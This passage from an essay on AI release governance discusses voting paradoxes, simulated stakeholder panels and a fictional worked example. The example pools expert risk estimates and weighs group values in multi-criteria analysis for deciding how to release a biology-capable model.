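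Requiring unanimity avoids comparisons between people because each group judges an option against its own requirement, but it also gives everyone a veto. If the model stays unreleased until all agree, the veto protects bystanders, but a competitor could also use it to block a model that would help almost everyone. Choosing the lottery that satisfies the most stakeholders would remove the veto, along with the protection it gives to those the lottery doesn't satisfy. For choices about a model's design, Bachmann and colleagues mention a compromise in which a group's power to rule out options roughly matches its share of the voters. This would give little protection to a small group that faces most of the risk.

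Voting on rankings does not require comparisons of value or unanimous agreement, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Public release | Vetted users only | Wait |
| Security researchers | Vetted users only | Wait | Public release |
| Open-access campaigners | Wait | Public release | Vetted users only |

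The campaigners' first choice is to wait, and their last is vetted access, which would let only a few organisations use a powerful model. Two groups out of three prefer public release to vetted access, two prefer vetted access to waiting, and two prefer waiting to public release. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. If an official first puts public release against vetted access, and then the winner against waiting, waiting wins. If the official starts with vetted access against waiting, public release wins the second vote.

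The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can remove every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
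- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Collective decisions are still possible under the theorem, but every method has to give something up. Weighted sums use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, so they require comparing that strength between people. A search for unanimous agreement may end without a decision. The median works well when the options lie on a single scale, such as from strict to loose, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The open-access campaigners don't fit this pattern because they prefer both extremes to the middle.

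People can also gain by giving false answers. In a weighted sum, a group can help its favourite by scoring a close rival at 0. In the lottery between light and strict filters, researchers who would accept 0.4 could claim to need 0.6. The only lottery left would give them 0.6 and the security staff 0.4. If the security staff also falsely demanded 0.5, the search would find no compromise even though one exists. Choo and colleagues deliberately leave such behaviour out of their model, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia list it among the limits of theirs. Voting does not remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any voting rule that does not use chance and lets any of three or more options win, either one voter always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

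Lotteries and votes could both be easier to accept if they were fair over a series of decisions, an idea Bachmann and colleagues also discuss. A group that lost over one release could have more say in the next. This is a sensible way to share inconvenience, but it does not help people whose first loss is a catastrophe.

### Stakeholders played by language models

Consulting real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models to simulate them. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses simulated stakeholders to find where different groups might agree or disagree about the risks of three AI applications. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, also use simulated stakeholders to make choices, in this case about Germany's energy system up to 2050. A single language model played ten stakeholders, including industry,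 households, trade unions, investors and environmental groups.

The simulated panel narrowed the candidates to four possible futures and agreed on criteria for judging them. Each simulated stakeholder set its own weights, and the panel agreed on a score for each future on each criterion. The ranking used the additive formula from the nuclear-waste studies, averaged over ten stakeholders with equal influence. The panel then discussed the ranking and chose one future. Transcripts of the whole project, which run to more than 250,000 words, let readers check how the panel arrived at each score.

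A full transcript does not show whether the simulated stakeholders resemble real ones, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with the choices of actual unions, households or investors. They also told the panel to prefer futures that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless it could justify an exception, so one of the most important value judgements came from the instructions. All ten stakeholders ran on the same model, and Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated experts who share a model tend to give very similar answers. Ross and Ross suggest using such panels as a "wind tunnel" for testing policies. An AI developer could use one to find missing criteria before meeting real stakeholders.

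Even a perfectly accurate simulation could not give consent, because consent is an act by which a person changes what others may do to them. A surgeon who is 99 per cent sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. The patient may want to know more, set conditions or change their mind, and can complain afterwards if the surgeon ignores the agreement. A simulated patient has no body at risk and cannot give permission. The problem is worse if an AI company uses its own model to simulate the people who might object to that model's release, because the company controls both the questions and the respondent.

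Ziosi and colleagues note that some researchers worry about "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for reflecting many people's values leave the underlying differences in power unchanged. A simulated panel could have this effect if a company presented the panel's approval as public support.

Nobody can ask future generations what they want, but on some questions a simulation might help people think about it. Courts and hospitals face a similar problem with unconscious patients, and they usually appoint a person to decide for them. That person can consult any evidence, including a simulation, but has to answer for the decision.

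## A worked example of an AI release decision

A small fictional case shows how one decision could combine expert estimates and group values. All its numbers are invented, and a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.

A developer has built a model that is unusually good at biology. It has three options:

- A: release the model to the general public now, with its present filters.
- B: release it to vetted organisations first.
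- C: delay for six months to improve the filters, then release it to the general public.

A regulator has already limited the probability of a severe incident to 0.5 per cent a year, or 1 in 200. A severe incident is one in which attackers use the model and at least 100 people die. This limit keeps the arithmetic simple and is not a recommendation. HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people at one industrial site is 25 times stricter.

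### Step 1: estimating the risk of a general release

An independent institute asks three experts, "If the developer releases the model to the public on 1 March with its present filters, what is the probability that attackers use it within 12 months in an incident that kills at least 100 people?"

In its first draft, the institute asked about deaths "caused by" the model. Nobody could check an answer to that, because it depends on what the attackers would have done without the model. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* recommends asking about quantities that someone could in principle observe. The final wording describes such a quantity, but it includes attacks that would have succeeded with some other tool, so it overstates the risk the model adds.

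The experts answer 0.2, 0.5 and 2 per cent. The institute can pool these answers in several ways.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Estimate | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.2 + 0.5 + 2) / 3 | 0.90% | No |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 | 0.58% | No |
| Median | The middle answer | 0.50% | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| Performance weights | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 | 0.47% | Yes |

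The performance weights come from calibration questions, as they did on Montserrat. The geometric mean gives a single high answer less influence than an ordinary average. All four rules are defensible, but they lead to different decisions about whether the developer may release the model. The institute therefore has to choose its rule before it sees the answers. Otherwise the developer could ask for all four results and report the lowest.

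With performance weights, the result depends on very small differences between them. If the institute moved two percentage points of weight from the second expert to the third, the estimate would rise to exactly 0.5 per cent. Calibration questions can't justify that much precision. Williams cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. But Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, consider about 8 to 10 good questions enough to set weights. Ten questions may well expose a badly overconfident expert, but they can't show that someone deserves a weight of 0.10 rather than 0.12.

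The institute could also tune the weights to maximise the score on the calibration questions. But in Calleo's simulation with eight experts, tuning put almost all the weight on one or two of them, and the pooled forecasts on new questions were little or no better than those from equal weights. Untuned performance weights produced errors 13 to 19 per cent smaller than equal weights did. In the fictional case, tuning might leave only the first expert, whose estimate of 0.2 per cent would pass easily.

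Whatever rule the institute chooses, it should also publish the equally weighted result. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, a study of inflation forecasts, describes equal weighting as hard to beat in practice. In its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, suggests using equal weighting as a benchmark for more elaborate methods.

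### What to do about a tenfold disagreement

The highest of the three answers is ten times the lowest, and no formula explains why. If the answers in a Delphi study fall into two groups, EFSA advises the organisers to run another round or take the disagreement back to the people who need the estimate.

Suppose the institute asks the experts for their reasons and learns that the first expects the filters to hold all year, while the third expects attackers to get around them within weeks. Professional testers could spend two weeks trying to break the filters. The experts could then answer again, and the test results might change the estimates more than any choice of weights would.

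This example uses three experts to keep the arithmetic simple, but that is too few for a real panel. Knol and colleagues report that experienced organisers recommend at least six experts and see less benefit from adding more after about 12. They put the cost of two days of meetings on air pollution with 12 experts at around 20,000 euros, a very small sum for an AI developer, though this excludes preparation and analysis.

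Time is a more serious obstacle. EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each round of a Delphi study, so two rounds could take 20 weeks, nearly as long as the delay in option C. EFSA also has a lighter procedure, whose minimum requirements include a question fixed in advance, a suitable and documented panel, basic training in probability, and enough time for the experts to read the evidence. A developer short of time could meet all of these.

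### Adding a safety margin

An estimate of 0.47 per cent is so close to the limit that small errors matter. Knol and colleagues cite evidence that slightly rewording a question can change the answers by 4 to 15 per cent. An increase of 7 per cent would push this estimate over the limit.

Suppose the regulator requires a safety margin of a factor of two, so the pooled estimate can be at most 0.25 per cent. Option A then fails under all four pooling rules, so the argument about weights no longer affects the result. A factor of two roughly covers the gap between the performance-weighted and equally weighted estimates. It doesn't cover the possibility that the third expert is right, because that expert's estimate of 2 per cent is more than four times the performance-weighted estimate.

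The dispute could also return even with the margin. If better filters halved every expert's risk estimate, the performance-weighted estimate would be about 0.24 per cent and would pass, but the equally weighted estimate would be 0.45 per cent and would fail. The regulator would then have to defend its pooling rule again.

### Step 2: comparing the three options

The regulator's limit can rule out an option but can't show which of the remaining options is best. Option A stays in the comparison, whatever its result in step 1, to show how different values affect its ranking.

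The institute uses multi-attribute decision analysis with three attributes. Third-party safety is the safety of people who don't use the model. User benefit is the model's value to its users. Fair access measures how evenly people can share in that benefit.

| Option | Third-party safety | User benefit | Fair access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B: vetted users first | 80 | 60 | 0 |
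| C: six months' delay | 100 | 0 | 40 |

On each attribute, the worst of the three options scores 0 and the best scores 100. Option B scores 0 for fair access because large laboratories would get a head start. Option C scores 40. It treats people alike, but the delay is harder on those who can't afford another good model.

Specialists provide these scores, and representatives of three groups provide the swing weights. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, also separates subject experts from the "decision stakeholders" whose preferences count. One person may fill both roles, but should not express preferences while acting as an expert.

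| Group | Weight on safety | Weight on benefit | Weight on access | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 70 | 60 | 34 |
| Non-users | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 70 | 84 |
| Users | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | 52 |

The developer's total for option A, for instance, is

0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 70

The developer and the users like A best, and the non-users like C best. Any of the three options can win, depending on how the institute combines the groups' views.

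| Rule for combining the groups | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of options | A | The developer and the users prefer it to both alternatives |
| Average, with all groups equal | B | B averages 60, C about 57 and A 50 |
| Average, with non-users counted twice | C | C averages 63.5, B 62.5 and A 42.5 |
| Each group rejects any total below 50 | B | Non-users reject A and the developer rejects C |

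Option B wins the equal average although no group puts it first and the users like it least of all.

There is a good argument for counting non-users twice, because they are by far the largest group, get the least from the model and didn't choose the risk. One objection is that their weights already reflect how much they care about safety, so counting them twice counts that concern twice. Whoever decides how much non-users count is making a political decision and should say so. The decision can change the result, because C overtakes B once non-users count for more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other groups.

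### How firm the ranking is

A sensitivity analysis gives clearer guidance about A than about the other two. A can beat B on the average only if either the developer or the users count more than four times as much as each of the other groups. Anyone who accepts averaging and thinks the groups deserve roughly similar influence therefore has a solid reason to reject A.

The choice between B and C is much closer. Suppose the safety score falls in a straight line as the yearly risk rises, and the risks are 0.47 per cent for A and 0.07 per cent for C. B's safety score of 80 then corresponds to a risk of 0.15 per cent. If B's risk were 0.18 per cent instead, its safety score would fall to about 72, and C would have the higher average. An increase of 0.03 percentage points in B's risk would therefore reverse the ranking, while the experts' estimates for A differed by 1.8 percentage points.

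The agreement on B is just as fragile. The users' total for B is exactly 50, the lowest they accept. If they moved one percentage point of weight from safety to fair access, their total would fall to 49.2 and they would reject B. Since the non-users reject A and the developer rejects C, no option would then be acceptable to everyone.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British guidance document, supports swing weighting partly because it shows how well a choice holds up under different assumptions. Here the developer's board would learn from it that more study of the vetting process is worth paying for before choosing between B and C. The results could also lead the board to look for a fourth option that the users would like better, such as vetted access with places reserved for small laboratories.

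### Why the highest score may still be unacceptable

Suppose every option were ten times as dangerous. The yearly risks would be 4.7 per cent for A, 1.5 per cent for B and 0.7 per cent for C, all above the regulator's limit of 0.5 per cent. The safety scores would still be 0, 80 and 100, because the scale runs only from the worst option to the best. With the same weights, B would again come first in the equal average, with 60 points. If the institute asked the groups again, they would probably give safety more weight, and C might then come first. Either way, the method would rank one option first even though all three exceed the limit.

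The Government Analysis Function warns that only the differences between such totals are meaningful, so a total of 60 is not a mark out of 100 for acceptability. The non-users' totals of 70 for B and 20 for A show that they prefer B by a wide margin, but not that they consider it three and a half times as good.

The groups' minimum total of 50 has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer adds option D, a general release with no filters. It is as useful and open as A but has a yearly risk of 2.07 per cent. D is now the worst option for safety, so A's safety score rises from 0 to 80 and the non-users' total for A rises from 20 to 84. Even if the non-users give safety more weight to allow for the wider range of risks, A still gets about 81, so they would no longer reject it, though it is as dangerous as before. A developer could exploit this by listing a reckless option it never meant to choose.

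The groups can protect themselves by setting their minimum requirements in real units. If the non-users refuse any option with a yearly risk above 0.2 per cent, they rule out A whatever the other options are. The Government Analysis Function also suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing options that fall short before the analysis begins.

That kind of requirement needs an estimate for every option, and the experts have so far estimated only A. The figures of 0.15 per cent for B and 0.07 per cent for C are assumptions. The institute would have to ask the panel to estimate both before anyone could accept either.

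The scores also leave out any particular fear people have of a rare disaster. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts can measure this fear only by asking people to choose between gambles.

### Step 3: keeping a record of the decision

Suppose the panel confirms the assumed risks for B and C, and the developer's board chooses B. The board rejects A because it fails the limit once the regulator applies its safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues write that justifying a decision to release a model involves documenting and validating the reasoning behind it. A record that someone else could check might contain the following.

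| Part of the record | Entry in the fictional case |
|---|---|
| Question | The final wording, and why the institute dropped "caused by" |
| Participants | How the institute chose the experts and the groups' representatives, who declined, and each person's ties to AI companies |
| Evidence | The test results and attack reports that participants saw, and when they saw them |
| Answers and reasons | 0.2, 0.5 and 2 per cent for A, with written reasons and any revisions, and the same for B and C |
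| Pooling rule | Performance weights, fixed before the answers arrived; 0.47 per cent for A, or 0.90 with equal weights |
| Weights on the attributes | The three sets of weights, who supplied them, and who decided to count the groups equally |
| Dissent | The third expert thinks 0.47 per cent is far too low; the non-users' representatives preferred C |
| Sensitivity | C overtakes B if B's risk is 0.18 per cent, or if non-users count 1.7 times as much as each other group |
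| Decision | The board chose B by five votes to two; the names and reasons of all seven members |
| Reopening | A severe incident, a successful attack on the vetting process, or six months passing |

The participants should write their entries as they work, because a board that reconstructs its reasons afterwards will be tempted to leave out any that didn't support its choice.

EFSA divides its records into three documents. A published report gives the result and its limits to the people who will use it. A longer technical document describes the process in enough detail for a reader to repeat it with different experts. Each expert can also ask for a confidential summary of how the organisers used his or her answers. The summary notes any sign of overconfidence. The two main documents together cover translations of the question, departures from the plan, and complaints from participants.

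EFSA also divides the work among three groups. One needs the estimate, another frames the question and picks the experts, and a third questions those experts. Outside contractors can do the second and third jobs where there might be a conflict of interest. An AI developer almost always has such a conflict, so it should supply evidence about its model but let someone else choose the experts.

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* asks assessors to list the sources of uncertainty they found and explain how they evaluated each one. The checklist in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* includes how the experts' judgements will eventually be used. This matters for AI because a company might ask for a rough estimate to guide its research and later cite it to defend a release. Knol and colleagues point out that experts may be willing to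 give a judgement for academic purposes but not as a basis for regulation, so the organisers should tell them at the start what the judgement is for.

Researchers often document expert judgement poorly, even in medicine, where it helps to decide which treatments to fund. *Expert opinion in decision-making* (Uttley, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies that consulted experts about health technologies. Only about four clearly reported enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and many left out how they had handled conflicts of interest. In a small follow-up survey, research methodologists tended to mark down even rigorous methods when they were poorly reported.

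Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers' structured safety arguments can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The same is true of the institute's record of the experts' answers, even if it is complete, because the experts may all have overlooked a particular kind of attack.

### Whether to name the experts

EFSA publishes the names and affiliations of everyone on a panel but identifies each answer only by a neutral label, such as "Expert 2". It fears that companies or authorities would otherwise press experts to justify their answers, or that experts would refuse to take part. The same fear is reasonable in AI, where a specialist may hope to work for the company whose model is under review.

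Panels differ in whether they name their experts. Among those that Knol and colleagues describe, one on air pollution invited its experts to become co-authors, and all but one accepted. Another, on food poisoning, promised not to print any names. When the organisers of several environmental health panels asked the experts what they wanted, 15 preferred public acknowledgement and 4 preferred to stay anonymous, according to *We're only in it for the knowledge?*. These answers don't count against EFSA's approach, because an expert can want credit for taking part without wanting their name beside a particular number.

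The main drawback of anonymous answers is that readers can't connect them with the experts' interests. If the first expert owned shares in the developer, removing that expert's answer would raise the equally weighted estimate for A from 0.9 to 1.25 per cent. If the third expert worked for a rival, removing only that expert's answer would lower the estimate to 0.35 per cent. A reader who sees three names and three unlabelled answers can't tell which answer to remove.

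An independent reviewer could hold the list that matches names to answers and publish the result with the answers of people who have a financial interest left out. This works better with a panel of 12 than with a panel of three, where readers could easily work out who gave which answer. EFSA likewise advises against describing an expert's background when only a few members of the panel share it.

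Whether to hide the experts' names from one another is a separate choice. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of research on food poisoning, notes that experts are more independent if they stay anonymous and never talk directly. But the organisers then can't check that everyone has understood the question. Having experts answer privately after a group discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, preserves some independence and gives the organisers some chance to check understanding.

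The case for anonymity is much weaker for the people who make the value judgements. A board member who votes for B is deciding what risk other people will bear, and those people ought to know who decided. The groups' representatives should also sign their weights, so that the users and non-users they claim to speak for can object. Where harassment is a real threat, the regulator could hold the names privately.

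### What to keep secret

The experts' reasons may be dangerous to publish. The third expert might have explained exactly how to get around the filters, which would help an attacker far more than the 2 per cent figure would. But that explanation is also the best evidence that the pooled estimate is too low, so removing it from the record altogether would weaken the case for caution.

EFSA recommends that outside contractors, bound by contract to confidentiality, run the process in sensitive cases. The recommendation is meant to protect the experts, but the same arrangement could also protect dangerous information. The institute could write two versions of the record. The public version would contain the question, the probabilities, the weights, the votes and a general account of the reasons. The full version would go to the regulator and a few reviewers with security clearance. The European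 code already requires developers to give the AI Office a detailed justification, so the full version would not add much work.

A developer could misuse this arrangement to hide things that are merely embarrassing. The institute can make that harder by marking every deletion in the public version, giving the type of reason for it, and letting a reviewer outside the company restore text that would not help an attacker. It should almost never delete the probabilities or the weights, because knowing, for example, that non-users put 80 per cent of their weight on safety would not help anyone build a weapon.

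Publishing those figures also lets another developer with a similar model start from the three experts' answers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* notes that clear reports allow other people to assess the judgements and use them in their own analysis.

### When to reopen the decision

The board's approval of B rests on assumptions that could fail within weeks. For each important assumption, the record should name an observable event that would suggest it has failed. For example, if the approval assumes that vetting keeps criminals out, a review should be triggered when an attacker uses even one stolen account to ask about pathogens. The record should also name the person who watches for these events and can suspend access while the experts answer again, because the model could otherwise run for months before the board meets.

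An expiry date on the approval covers changes that nobody predicted. If the approval lapses after six months, the developer has to justify continuing all over again, and has less to gain from overlooking bad news.

Reopening the decision is also more useful under B than under A. Under B, the developer could withdraw the model from a few hundred vetted organisations and examine how each had used it. After a general release, it could still switch the model off, but it would be unlikely to trace everyone who had already learned something dangerous. None of the three attributes measures how easily the developer could limit the damage from a mistake. If the institute had included that as a fourth attribute, B's lead over A would probably have been larger.
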